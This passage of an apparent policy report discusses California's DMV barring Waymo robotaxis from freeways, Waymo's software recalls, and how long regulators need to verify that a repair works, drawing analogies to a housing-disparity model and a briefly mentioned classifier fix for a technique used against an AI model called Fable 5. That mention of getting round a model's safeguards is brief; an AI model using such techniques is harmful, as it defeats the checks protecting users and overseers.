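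From 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways. The restriction covered its permits for both passenger service and driverless testing (*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026). Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets, where the order did not apply (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). It had offered them in five areas, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026). The same software drove the cars in every state, so a fault found in California was a good reason to stop elsewhere. The thirty agencies that license our housing model would be in a similar position if one of them found a disparity.

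Waymo says its technology does better than comparable human drivers and drastically reduces crashes that cause injuries, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The company also said the closed-lane incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

Neither statement shows that the cars were safe around roadworks. A good overall record can hide a serious problem in one place, as the pooled hiring results did. The lack of collisions is weak evidence because there were so few incidents. *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026) reports 11 entries into closed freeway lanes. Even if each entry had a 24% chance of a collision, there would be about a 5% chance of no collisions in all 11. The DMV acted before anyone was hurt, which an agency can't do if it waits for injury data.

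If Waymo is right about its overall record, that record is a better argument for restricting the service than for leaving it alone. Suspending the whole service would have sent many passengers back to human drivers, who would crash more. The DMV instead left Waymo free to operate on city streets. The freeway restriction may still reduce safety if people who would have taken a Waymo on the freeway now travel with a human driver. The DMV has to weigh that against the danger to construction workers, who get no benefit from the ride.

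The DMV's restriction stays in place until Waymo demonstrates to the department that it has taken effective corrective action. The published condition sets no required mileage or maximum incident rate. Waymo has continued freeway testing with trained specialists, according to EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026).

On 19 November Waymo filed two safety recalls, which for its cars means updating the software. The recalls covered all 4,488 of its vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Waymo had already finished the update that helps the cars obey police officers directing traffic, but was still working on the one for closed freeway lanes. Hale reported on 28 November that there was no final fix and the cars remained off the freeways.

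### How long it takes to test a repair

The July return shows the risk of restarting a repaired system before there is good evidence that the repair works. Waymo may have had another failure of this kind. According to Claims Journal, federal regulators are investigating whether an update in late 2025 failed to stop its cars from passing stopped school buses, and most of the violations came after the company said it had deployed the fix.

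When a fault is rare, a regulator can easily mistake a quiet period for a successful repair. If a fleet entered a closed lane about once a month and an update made no difference, there would still be a 37% chance of no entries in the first month after the update and a 5% chance of none in the first three. A regulator that restored full service after one quiet month would therefore often approve a useless repair. To gather evidence sooner, it could ask Waymo to send test cars past many construction sites, with a specialist ready to take over.

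Anthropic could test its repair much faster because it could try the same technique on Fable 5 repeatedly and count how often the classifier blocked it. That helps explain why Fable 5 was back in less than three weeks. However, the test covered a known technique and couldn't show how the model would respond to an undiscovered one.

A disparity takes longer to test than either, because no single claim or trial run can show that it is gone. As calculated earlier, our smaller agency would need about ten months of claims for a good chance of showing that a repaired model's gap was under three points. It could get a first answer sooner by running the repaired model on last year's claims, since it already knows most of their outcomes. But if the provider had used those claims to make the repair, the model would probably look fairer on them than on new ones. The agency should therefore withhold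 some of the old claims from the provider and test the model on those. It should then use the model on a small share of new claims while the analyst keeps counting.
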